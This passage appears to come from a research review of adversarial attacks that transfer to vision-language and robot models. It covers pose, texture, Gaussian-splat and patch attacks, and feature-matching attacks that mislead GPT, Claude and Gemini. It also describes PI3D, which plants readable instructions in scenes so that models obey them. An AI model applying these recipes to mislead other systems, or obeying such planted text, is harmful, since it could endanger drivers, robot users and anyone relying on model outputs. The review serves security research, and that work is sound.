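As printed, this loss depends almost entirely on the picture's similarity to the true label. Suppose the list has 80 labels, as in the tests on GPT-4o, and a picture of a cup has a similarity of 0.30 to "cup" and 0.20 to every other label. Lowering the similarity to "cup" to 0.20 raises the loss by about 0.1. Raising the similarity to one wrong label to 0.35 instead would make CLIP choose that label, but the loss would rise by only 0.002. The search therefore makes the object look less like what it is, without favouring any particular wrong label.

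The fixed phrase may also affect whether poses transfer. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that CLIP models recognised oddly posed objects better when the text included words such as "rotated" or "upside-down". Some of AdvDreamer's poses may therefore work because the picture doesn't match the phrase, and these might not mislead a model that never sees the phrase.

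Unless constrained, the search also finds distorted or floating objects, because these mislead CLIP too. To discourage this, Ruan and colleagues trained a model to rate each picture's visual realism and physical plausibility on a five-point scale, using ratings that GPT-4o produced and volunteers corrected. On 175 pictures, the model's ratings were within one point of human ratings 67.8% of the time. This is only moderate agreement, since two sets of uniformly random scores would be that close 52% of the time.

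In tests on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the naturalness score raised GPT-4o's average ratings of the pictures from 1.60 to 2.52 for realism and from 1.39 to 2.57 for plausibility, and it reduced attack strength by 5.4 points. The printed objective has the wrong sign and would reward unnatural pictures, but these ratings suggest that the code is correct.

### An evolution strategy on the surrogate

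Gradients are hard to pass through the diffusion steps, so AdvDreamer searches without them. It uses CMA-ES, which keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the six numbers. In each round it draws a batch of settings, builds the pictures and keeps the ten with the highest loss. It then selects the five most natural of those and moves the centre of the distribution to the average of their settings. If the five yaw angles were 100°, 110°, 120°, 130° and 140°, the new centre would be 120°. It also widens the distribution in directions that have worked before.

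Fifteen rounds take about 17 minutes per photograph on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Ruan and colleagues call the method query-based, but all the queries go to the surrogate. GPT-4o's answers never guide the search, so their test on it is a transfer attack. (It is not completely independent of GPT-4o, whose ratings helped train the naturalness score, though those ratings concern picture quality and not what the object is.)

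The result is a distribution of misleading poses and the single pose at its centre, called the "optimised pose" below.

### Transfer among open models

The optimised poses reduce classification accuracy on open models far more than random poses do. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for three of these models. The random column averages the results of ten random poses per photograph.

| Victim | Clean | Random pose | Pose found on OpenCLIP | Pose found on BLIP | Pose found on the victim |
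|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 98.0 | 62.6 | – | 34.7 | 18.0 |
| BLIP | 83.0 | 56.0 | 30.7 | – | 17.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 32.0 | 27.7 | 18.7 |

A pose found on BLIP lowers BLIP's accuracy by 38.7 points more than a random pose does. A pose found on OpenCLIP lowers it by 25.3 points more than a random pose, so about two thirds of the extra drop transfers. The fraction is about the same from BLIP to OpenCLIP and from OpenCLIP to BLIP-2, and about three quarters from BLIP to its successor, BLIP-2.

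Ruan and colleagues blame these models' training data, which contains few pictures of objects in certain poses. This is the shared-gaps explanation of transfer, and it suits poses better than pixel noise because the search adjusts only six numbers, which leaves few ways to exploit a quirk of one encoder. The experiment doesn't test the explanation, though, because nobody counted the poses in the training data.

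Ruan and colleagues also correctly report that poses drawn from the whole distribution lose less strength in transfer than the pose at its centre, but the drawn poses are weaker to begin with. Ten poses drawn from the distribution found on BLIP leave BLIP itself with an average accuracy of 51.3%, only 4.7 points below its accuracy on random poses.

### GPT-4o against the random-pose control

The surrogate for the two commercial models was OpenAI's open CLIP encoder. A GPT-based judge marked answers to visual questions as right or wrong and scored captions out of 30. The captions came from the COCO and NoCaps datasets.

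| Model and test | Clean | Random pose | Optimised pose | Lost to random pose | Further loss from optimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions (%) | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, questions (%) | 68.6 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 16.9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o, COCO captions | 25.0 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, COCO captions | 23.3 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, NoCaps captions | 24.9 | 20.9 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
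| GPT-4o-mini, NoCaps captions | 23.0 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

On visual questions, random poses account for 76% of GPT-4o's drop in performance and 65% of GPT-4o-mini's. The search for misleading poses matters least for GPT-4o-mini on COCO, where random poses cause over 90% of the drop. On NoCaps, the search causes most of the drop for both models.

That contrast between the datasets may not mean much. It reverses for GPT-4o under CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption's wording with captions written by people, with random poses causing 48% of the loss on COCO and 64% on NoCaps. Neither metric is ideal. CIDEr penalises GPT-4o's style, giving its captions of clean COCO pictures 51.2, while LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, gets 126.1. The GPT judge gives up to ten of its 30 points for a confident tone, so a model loses points for sensibly writing "this may be a washing machine".

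Ruan and colleagues attacked five open models through their own image encoders, and the optimised poses still lowered scores on visual questions by only 2.5 to 9.4 points more than random poses did. GPT-4o's 6-point figure falls in the middle of that range, so the lack of access to its encoder doesn't seem to explain the small effect. A more likely reason is that many questions about a picture can be answered without naming the object that moved.

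### Whether 300 images are enough

With 300 pictures per dataset, sampling error alone is nearly 6 points either way at an accuracy of 50.3%. If the random and optimised conditions had used different pictures, the gap between them would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so a gap of 6.0 points could easily be due to chance.

Both conditions used the same pictures, which makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on figures that the paper doesn't give. Suppose there were one question and one random pose per picture. A gap of 6 points is then 18 answers. If optimising the pose spoiled 38 answers and rescued 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it spoiled 68 and rescued 50, the averages would be identical and chance would remain plausible. (The real count must be a little different, since no whole number of answers out of 300 gives 75.4%.)

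The whole distribution gives a steadier comparison because, like the random control, it averages ten poses per picture. GPT-4o scored 50.7% on these poses and 56.3% on the random ones, a similar gap. Scores were also lower on the optimised pose than on the random ones in all six rows of the table and for all five open models. These results share pictures, so they aren't independent, but they make it likely that the search lowers GPT-4o's score. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the data fit 2 points as well as 10.

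### Pose or reconstruction?

The random-pose control doesn't show how much of the 19.1 points comes from the pose. Every altered picture also went through the reconstruction software, which has to generate the back of an object from a picture that shows only its front. If GPT-4o fails to recognise a fire truck from behind, the generated back may be the cause.

The supplement contains some evidence for this suspicion. It compares attack success rates on matching ImageNet categories for several sources of pictures. Two collections of real photographs, taken to include unusual poses and viewpoints, misled GPT-4o 0.0% and 2.0% of the time. The rate was 4.5% for ViewFool, 7.6% for GMVFool and 38.4% for AdvDreamer. GPT-4o therefore handles many unusual views of real objects well, and something specific to AdvDreamer's pictures misleads it much more often.

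Poor picture quality in general is not enough to explain why AdvDreamer's pictures misled GPT-4o, because GMVFool's were rated less natural and misled it far less. The cause could be a convincing picture of a wrongly guessed shape. It could also be the object's size or position, since AdvDreamer can shrink the object and move it within the scene. A simple control to separate these possibilities would be to rebuild the object, return it to its original pose, size and place, and ask GPT-4o the same questions.

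Another problem is that the reference answers to the visual questions describe the original photograph, and turning an object can change the right answer to a question such as "Which way is the bus facing?" Ruan and colleagues don't describe removing such questions.

### Poses that misled an open classifier

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, avoid the reconstruction problem by rendering finished 3D models. Their experiment works as a simple transfer test, although they did not design it as an attack. They rotated each of 51 objects into 180 random poses and ran EfficientNet, an open image classifier, on the images. For each object, they kept an unusual pose that EfficientNet got right and, where one existed, one it got wrong. Commercial models then chose between the correct name and a wrong one.

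| Model | Accuracy on all unusual poses (%) | Drop on the poses that misled EfficientNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7 | 4.7 |

The last column compares unusual poses with other unusual poses, so it better isolates the effect of using a surrogate to choose poses than AdvDreamer's clean-to-adversarial figures do. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared many of EfficientNet's weaknesses, while the Gemini models shared few. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% and did about equally well on both kinds of pose, so the misleading poses didn't simply produce bad pictures.

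The test has weaknesses of its own. It used only 96 pictures of unusual poses, so GPT-4o's 18-point drop has a margin of error of about 14 points. The wrong name offered as an answer was usually EfficientNet's own mistake or its second guess, and a wrong name that one network chose may be more likely to mislead another. Still, the range from 2.7 to 32 points is a reason not to generalize AdvDreamer's result on GPT-4o to commercial models in general. Ruan and colleagues report no test of AdvDreamer on Gemini.

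### Real objects on video

Anyone can reproduce a misleading pose by hand, which is an advantage over most digital attacks. Ruan and colleagues photographed 12 traffic and household objects, used OpenCLIP to find a misleading pose for each, and then filmed the real objects while turning them to match, producing 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 100% on the natural photographs, 0% on the computer-made adversarial pictures and 51.3% on the video frames.

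Recognition rates for individual objects varied widely around that average. OpenCLIP recognised the shoe in every frame and the laptop in 99.5%, but the fire truck in 1.0%, the trash bin in 0.4% and the water jug in none. Frames of one object in one pose are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 3,807. Treating each object as one observation gives a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way.

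The only other model attacked was LLaVA-1.5, an open model. It never picked the water jug's name from a list, yet it answered a true-or-false question about the same object correctly 99.5% of the time, so the form of the question can determine whether an attack counts as successful. The experiment shows that some poses remain harmful without any reconstruction software, but not that they mislead a commercial model. It also included no video of random poses for comparison.

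### MM3DTBench

Ruan and colleagues collected 215 of their hardest pictures, including some of the physical reproductions, into a benchmark, MM3DTBench. They tested 13 models on identifying the object, both in free answers and by choosing from four options. GPT-4o came first, with 47.4% on free answers and 69.3% on multiple choice, followed by GPT-4o-mini with 46.5% and 58.6%. Claude 3 came second to last, with 24.2% and 35.8%. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

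The benchmark ranks models on difficult pictures but does not measure transfer, because it has no scores for the same objects in their original poses. Without those scores, readers cannot tell whether the pose misled a model or the model would have misnamed the object in its original pose too. The low score for Claude 3 may partly reflect general weakness on such pictures. In Ollikka and colleagues' two-choice test, Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% on the unusual poses, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the poses that had misled EfficientNet made almost no difference to it.

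### Newer commercial models

There seem to be no published AdvDreamer results for commercial models released in 2025 or 2026. Several studies have tested such models on rotation and viewpoint without an attacker, and their results suggest that GPT-4o's performance is a poor predictor of how its successors perform.

The most direct comparison is in *VISTA* (2026), which gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 identical pictures of household appliances and their parts. GPT-4o found the front of the object in 55.9% of 68 cases and GPT-5.4 in 92.6%. A model that understands an object's orientation should be harder to mislead by turning it, although finding the front is a different task from recognizing the object. GPT-5.4 is still uneven at judging orientation. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), which tests how well models judge an object's turn about its vertical axis, its results ranged from 97.9 on one measure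 to 34.6 on another.

*MultiView-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views, reports rapid progress on its real-world 3D task, from 6% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 49% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The kind of picture also matters. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether one picture could be a rotated copy of another. When the correct answer was yes, GPT-5.2 gave it for 99.0% of photographs but only 84.8% of sketches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it for 85.3% and 73.2%. These were flat rotations of the whole image, but the pattern suggests that newer models rely on colour, texture and background to recognise a turned object. AdvDreamer's pictures keep all three, while a plain grey render of a mesh or point cloud has almost none of them, so a pose that does little harm in a realistic scene might do more in a plain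 render.

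## What has been tested with altered objects and reconstructed scenes?

An attacker who prints a pattern on a mug or repaints a car controls the object, but not the pixels that reach the model. Distance, angle, light and the camera all affect the picture, so the attack has to work despite changes in any of them.

Distance alone can erase a fine pattern. A mug that is 200 pixels wide in a photograph taken from one metre is about 20 pixels wide from ten metres. Each pixel in the distant photograph blends about 100 pixels of the close one, so noise that alternates between slightly lighter and slightly darker mostly averages out. Printers and cameras also shift colours, which can hide a change of a few steps on a 255-step scale.

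### Averaging the loss over many views

The usual remedy is to optimise the object's surface over many views at once. Let $T$ be the texture and $R(T, v)$ the picture of the object under conditions $v$, which include the camera's position, the lighting and any blur. The attacker looks for

$$\max_T\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(R(T,v)),\, y\big)\Big] \;\approx\; \max_T\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M(R(T,v_i)),\, y\big),$$

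where $M$ is the model, $y$ is the right answer and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model's answer is far from $y$. In practice, the attacker renders a few random views at each step and changes the texture in the direction that raises their average loss. This method is called expectation over transformation (EoT). CW-EOT, one of the attacks on deepfake detectors, applied it to flat pictures.

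A high average increase in loss across views doesn't guarantee that an attack works from most angles. Suppose one texture raises the loss by 9 from the front and by nothing from four other sides, while another raises it by 2 from all five. The averages are 1.8 and 2, so the search selects the second. But if the first texture raised the frontal loss by 12, its average would be 2.4 and the search would select it, even though it works from only one side. Capping the loss for each view would reduce this problem.

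### Textures that disrupt robots

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) optimised textures against vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. They used four models whose weights they had: OpenVLA, its extension OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its successor π0.5.

The robot simulator, MuJoCo, provides no gradient from the picture back to the texture. Chen and colleagues therefore draw the target object again in a differentiable renderer, with the same pose, camera and lighting, and paste it over the simulator's picture. The attacker can then compute how changing the object's colours would change the robot's movements.

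A task lasts hundreds of frames, and some matter more than others. The attack estimates each frame's importance from how quickly an image encoder's features change between frames. In one example, the frame in which the robot grasps the object scores 0.90 and an early frame scores 0.20. OpenVLA failed 88.1% of its tasks when the attack weighted frames by these scores, compared with 82.1% when every frame counted equally.

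The attack also stores one colour for each vertex of the object's mesh and blends the colours in between. This keeps the texture smooth, which should stop it from overfitting to one model. The main results compare this texture with an ordinary one only in white-box attacks, so they don't show whether it improves transfer.

The table shows task failure rates in simulation, in per cent, averaged over the four task groups in the LIBERO benchmark. The last column gives the rise in failures from the transferred texture divided by the rise from an untargeted white-box attack on the same victim model.

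| Surrogate | Victim | No attack | Transferred texture | White-box attack | Share of white-box rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 87 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | 24.1 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 77 |
| π0 | π0.5 | 2.8 | 54.8 | 69.3 | 78 |
| π0.5 | π0 | 4.6 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 83 |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 4.6 | 39.7 | 71.8 | 52 |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 2.8 | 32.1 | 69.3 | 44 |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 24.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 | 44 |
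| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.7 | 76.0 | 53 |

Attacks keep 77 to 87% of their white-box effect when transferred between related models, and 44 to 53% when transferred between the two families. Random noise on the object raised the average failure rate by at most 7 points, so most of the transferred effect comes from the optimisation.

These rates probably overstate how well the same textures would mislead a model that answers questions about pictures. A robot can fail a task through a single bad movement. If a texture had a 1% chance of ruining each of 100 movements, and the robot could never recover from a ruined one, the robot would fail 63% of the time. A chatbot that looks at one picture gives the attacker only one chance. All four models also perform the same benchmark tasks, so they may have learned from similar demonstrations, which would help the attack transfer between them.

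The texture changes can also be large. Chen and colleagues tested budgets from 16/255 to 64/255 and found that larger budgets improved transfer. The largest is eight times the 8/255 used against the deepfake detectors.

The physical test used 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial objects, which a Franka Panda arm with a single camera picked up and placed. The adversarial textures caused failure rates of 66.8 to 67.6%. Flat adversarial patches caused rates of 40.8 to 50.8%, or 49.8 to 56.6% when optimised with expectation over transformation (EoT). A texture that wraps around the object therefore seems to remain more effective than a patch when viewed through a real camera.

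How much the textures raised the arm's failure rate is less clear, because the main text doesn't give the rate with ordinary printed objects. It also doesn't report a physical trial in which the texture came from a different model than the one controlling the arm, so transfer was shown only in simulation.

### Scenes that change with the viewing angle

An attacker can also alter a digital copy of a scene. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, each with its own position, size, shape and orientation. To draw a pixel, the software goes through the blobs along the line of sight from front to back:

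$$I = \sum_j c_j\,\alpha_j \prod_{l<j}(1-\alpha_l).$$

Here $c_j$ is the colour of blob $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its opacity. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour. A second blob with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 40%, and whatever lies behind them supplies the last 20%.

A blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction, which lets the scene reproduce reflections. Each blob usually stores 27 numbers for this, nine each for red, green and blue. In a simplified version with two numbers, a blob's brightness might be $0.5 + 0.4\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the viewing direction's angle from vertical. The blob would look bright from above (0.9) and medium grey from the side (0.5).

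In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid a simulated car from overhead cameras by making its appearance depend on the viewing angle. They built the scene from 210 pictures, in which the car looked normal from 110 angles, like road from 80 overhead angles and like a stop sign from 20 angles behind it. YOLOv8, an open object detector, found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

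That comparison changes the camera angle as well as the car's appearance, and YOLOv8 is poor at detecting cars from above. In the group's later tests, YOLOv8 detected the unaltered car in only 50 overhead views, while the older YOLOv3 detected it in 126. Some of the 78 misses might therefore have happened without the attack.

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, developed the method further and corrected for this by counting only views in which a detector found the unaltered object. The attacker starts with a downloaded scene file, renders about 25 views from the chosen direction, and has an image generator repaint the object in each. The attacker then adjusts the blobs to minimise

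$$\alpha \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{attack views}} \mathcal{L}(I_\theta(c), \tilde{x}_c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{other views}} \mathcal{L}(I_\theta(c), I_0(c)).$$

In this formula, $I_\theta(c)$ is the new scene from camera position $c$, $\tilde{x}_c$ is the repainted picture and $I_0(c)$ is the original view. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two sums. The first sum makes the disguise appear where the attacker wants it. The second keeps the object normal elsewhere, and without it the disguise spread into neighbouring views.

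The table shows the revised paper's attack success rates, in per cent, against six detectors that the attacker had no access to.

| Detector | Car as grass | Car as road | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 42.9 | 11.1 | 48.0 | 19.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 48.3 | 40.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 58.1 | 47.9 |
| YOLOv11 | 57.6 | 81.5 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 87.7 | 89.2 | 83.8 | 46.7 |
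| DETR | 75.4 | 42.1 | 53.9 | 38.3 |
| All views pooled | 65.4 | 50.7 | 58.6 | 40.3 |

The pooled rates combine the views from all detectors, so a detector that found the unaltered object in more views has more weight. Hull and colleagues write that no single detector dominates the pooled rates, but YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, the two that resisted the road disguise best, together supply 48% of the car views. Weighting the detectors equally raises the rate for the road disguise from 50.7% to 59.2%, and for grass from 65.4% to 71.1%.

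Repainting the car to look like grass misled several detectors, but a person looking at the same view might miss the car too. The attacker never uses a surrogate detector, so this is not a transfer attack. The results show that an attacker can hide a misleading picture inside a 3D scene, but they provide little evidence about whether two models share a weakness that people don't have.

Some of the scenes came from photographs of real objects, but the disguise exists only in the scene file. Hull and colleagues leave tests on physical objects to later work. Ordinary paint would not fully reproduce the effect because it doesn't change colour as freely with the viewing angle. However, a car roof painted to look like road would hide the car from above without splatting.

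### Attacks on models that reconstruct scenes

Splatting normally requires a separate optimisation for each scene, but feed-forward models predict all the blobs from a few photographs in a single pass. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three such research models, DepthSplat, NoPoSplat and AnySplat, by changing each pixel of the two input photographs by at most 8/255. All the tests were digital, and the paper mentions commercial reconstruction services only as motivation.

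Qiao and colleagues made adversarial photographs using full access to one model at a time, and tested them on the other two. Their measures of damage included the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and LPIPS. PSNR reflects the average squared pixel error, and a drop of 10 means this error has grown tenfold. LPIPS compares pictures by the features a neural network extracts from them, and a higher value means a greater difference. In the table, each transfer column gives the range over the two surrogates, which are the models used to make the photographs.

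| Victim | PSNR, clean | PSNR, transfer | PSNR, white-box | LPIPS, clean | LPIPS, transfer | LPIPS, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.09 | 20.10–20.32 | 6.82 | 0.228 | 0.294–0.406 | 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | 22.50 | 22.02–22.36 | 8.82 | 0.165 | 0.265–0.310 | 0.692 |
| AnySplat | 18.94 | 17.86–18.15 | 10.20 | 0.271 | 0.440–0.454 | 0.658 |

Transfer almost completely fails when measured by PSNR. For DepthSplat, the transferred attacks raise the squared error by about a fifth to a quarter, while the white-box attack raises it about 27-fold. Qiao and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks are infeasible for these models and attribute this to differences in architecture and pretraining.

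The failure looks less complete when measured by LPIPS, with transferred attacks doing between 18 and 49% of the white-box damage. Part of this may be the added noise showing up in the reconstruction, since a model that faithfully copied the noise would also score worse. The transfer comparison has no control using photographs with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the damage comes from the attack.

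The conclusion is also too broad for the attack tested. Each perturbation came from a standard gradient attack on one surrogate, with no random changes to the input and no averaging over several surrogates. Those techniques often improve transfer substantially, so the experiment shows only that a basic attack transfers poorly between these three models.

Their main attacks are instead query attacks, which search for changes that make the victim's reconstructions worse. To shorten the search, the attacker changes only the smoother patterns in each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves 9 numbers per colour to adjust instead of 64. On one set of scenes, this raised DepthSplat's LPIPS to 0.581, close to the white-box value. But the search runs for 10,000 rounds, and one version needs 80 reconstructions per round. That comes to 800,000 requests for a single pair of photographs, which would be expensive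 on a commercial service.

Even a successful transferred attack might not mislead a vision-language model given the reconstructed scene, because most of what the scene depicts seems to remain intact. In the transfer test, the CLIP feature similarity between DepthSplat's output and the true views fell only from 0.956 to 0.927 at worst, whereas it fell to 0.677 in the white-box attack.

### Tests on commercial models

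Two other studies did include commercial models. *Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) presents PI3D, an attack that places objects with writing on them in a scene. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that adds adversarial patches to photographs of roads.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Did surrogate and victim differ? | Commercial victims | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
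| Tex3D | Object's texture | Yes, in the transfer tests | None | Simulated transfer; separate physical trials |
| ComplicitSplat | Scene file | No surrogate detector | None | Digital |
| AdvSplat | Input photographs | Yes, in the transfer tests | None | Digital |
| PI3D | Object with readable text | No adversarial texture to transfer | GPT and Gemini models | Virtual and real places |
| PhysPatch | Patch in a road scene | Yes | Including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Patches inserted into photographs |

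In PI3D, the object might be an office whiteboard with a written instruction to describe the place as a library. The attack works if the model reads and follows the instruction. The same instruction can work on two models because both can read it, even if their encoders respond quite differently to an adversarial texture. Success on several commercial models is therefore not evidence that perturbations transfer between them.

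PhysPatch is more relevant to the question because Guo and colleagues build the patches using open image encoders. They choose a wrong description, generate a picture of it, and optimise the patch until the encoders' features for the whole road scene resemble those of the picture. Before each optimisation step, they crop the scene at random but always keep the patch in view, since a crop without it would give no gradient for updating the patch. They also use expectation over transformation (EoT).

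The tests used 992 photographs from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, with "stop sign" as the target answer. The attack succeeded 40.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4. IAP, an older patch attack, succeeded 1.5%, 0.1% and 0.3% of the time on the same models. No photograph produced the target answer without a patch, so these results are good evidence that patches built on open encoders affected closed models.

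It is harder to tell what transferred, because the objective limits the patch's area but not its contents. Matching the features of a stop sign could produce a patch that a person would also call a stop sign, in which case a model that gave the same answer would be correct. Showing the patches to people would help settle this. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to choose where to place the patch and to draw the target picture. This may have made the attack more effective against GPT-4o, but it can't explain the results on Claude.

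These success rates also don't account for the difficulties of using a real object. Software inserted each patch into an existing photograph, so the patch didn't have to work after being printed, in changing light or as a car approached.

Other driving studies have attacked open models. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) reports success rates of 46.2 to 96.5% against three such models for an attack that changes the pixels of driving videos. The paper measures success by how few words the answers before and after the attack share, so a reworded answer with the same meaning could count as a success.

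Bin Jahlan and colleagues also describe earlier work in which physical patches transferred strongly between the driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, especially when the models shared a CLIP-based encoder. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses the same three models and the threat from printed patches. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a pattern for the vehicle itself, which Bin Jahlan and colleagues describe as physically achievable and robust to changes in viewpoint and scale.

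A brief search found no study that tested a commercial vision-language model on a real object with a texture optimised on another model, but the search was too limited to rule one out. Such a test would not be difficult. Researchers could optimise a texture on several open encoders, print the object, photograph it from many angles and distances, and send the pictures to GPT, Claude and Gemini. They would also need to photograph a plain copy and a copy with an equally strong random pattern, in the same positions and light, to separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the object looking odd.

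## How far do image perturbations transfer to current commercial models?

GPT, Claude and Gemini receive a 3D object as one or more pictures, so an attacker who controls the picture file can render an ordinary chair and slightly change the pixels without changing the 3D object. Researchers have tested this kind of attack on commercial models much more thoroughly than any attack on 3D data, although mostly with photographs of everyday scenes. Nie and colleagues got GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lighter versions of Gemini and Grok to describe a scene of their choosing for 77 to 86% of the altered pictures, without querying these models while making the pictures.

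### Matching the features of a target picture

The attacker starts with a source picture $x$, which the victim will receive in altered form, and a target picture $x_{tar}$, which shows what the victim should describe. With $M$ open encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$ as surrogates, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{tar})\big).$$

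This is Liu and Cheung's targeted vision attack with a photograph in place of the vase's point cloud. It works on the victim model if that model's own encoder encodes images in a similar way.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to AttackVLM, which Yunqing Zhao and colleagues published in 2023. AttackVLM used CLIP and BLIP as surrogates, and in its tests, matching a target image worked better than matching a target caption. But Li and colleagues found that it succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

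They examined failed attempts by AttackVLM and two other attacks and found that the perturbations resembled uniform noise, with little recognisable structure. The attacked models often detected that something was wrong and described the image as "blurry" or "abstract". Such vague answers made up 6 to 29% of the failures on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 45 to 76% on Gemini 2.0.

The main change in Li and colleagues' own attack, M-Attack, is that at every step the attacker crops a random part of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size and moves its features towards the target's. Many parts of the picture then have to carry the target's content. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures instead, the picture's features in the surrogate models came closest to the target's, but the attack did worst on the commercial models because the search had overfitted to the surrogates.

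M-Attack uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates, and the effect of removing one depended on the victim model. Leaving out one version cut the success rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Leaving out another cut the success rate on GPT-4o to 66%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder therefore has a good reason to use several surrogates.

Later attacks keep the objective and refine the matching. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same group's earlier FOA-Attack. FOA-Attack sorts the features of small patches into clusters and pairs clusters in the altered picture with similar ones in the target. If the target shows a cat on a sofa, one cluster might cover fur and another fabric. MPCAttack adds encoders trained by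 methods other than CLIP's. The M-Attack-V2 paper, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), reports that two heavily overlapping crops can have gradients at nearly right angles, so successive steps of M-Attack may be nearly unrelated. M-Attack-V2 combines several crops to get a steadier direction.

### What O-Attack adds

Nie and colleagues' O-Attack uses the same three surrogates as M-Attack and changes four things.

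The first two changes are the use of late layers and random dropout. O-Attack averages the similarity over several late layers of each encoder, and it increases the share of each surrogate that dropout may switch off as the search goes on. A perturbation that relies on a few units then stops working on the surrogate, so the search has to find another. The third change is to use captions as well as pictures, moving the altered picture's features towards descriptions of the target and away from descriptions of the source.

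The last change favours perturbations that work consistently across surrogates and crops, because one that works on only one of two surrogates is less likely to work on a third model. The attacker maximises the average similarity minus a penalty on its variance. Suppose one perturbation has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 on two surrogates, and another has 0.45 on both. An ordinary search would select the first, because its average is 0.5. But its variance is 0.09, so a penalty weight of 1 lowers its score to 0.41, and O-Attack selects the second.

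The table shows targeted success rates in per cent, averaged over GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7 |
| Agreement only | 59.8 |
| Agreement and captions | 60.7 |
| Agreement, late layers and dropout | 64.2 |
| Agreement, captions and late layers | 71.2 |
| All four | 81.4 |

Late layers add 10.5 points to the version with agreement and captions, and random dropout adds another 10.2. Agreement seems to add the most, 20.1 points over M-Attack, but some of that gain may come from the crops, because O-Attack averages several at each step while M-Attack uses one. The complete attack lost up to 9.7 points when Nie and colleagues used fewer crops. Captions add 0.9 points to agreement alone but 17.2 points when the other parts are present.

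The figure for dropout is the least certain. Three other schedules for increasing or decreasing dropout averaged 72.7 to 75.8%, only 1.5 to 4.6 points above the version without it. The intermediate versions' success rates are also whole percentages, which suggests that Nie and colleagues tested them on about 100 pictures, compared with 1,000 for the complete attack. A difference between the two sets of pictures could account for some of the final increase.

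The gain from late layers is better evidence than the similarity measurements that prompted their use, because the rest of the attack stayed the same. However, it doesn't show that the layers help because they resemble the victim model's.

The average was 81.4% with three surrogates and between 60.0% and 74.9% with fewer. Adding a fourth, which has the same architecture as one of the first three but different training data, raised it only to 82.2%, probably because the four CLIP models share many of the same quirks.

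### Success rates on ten models

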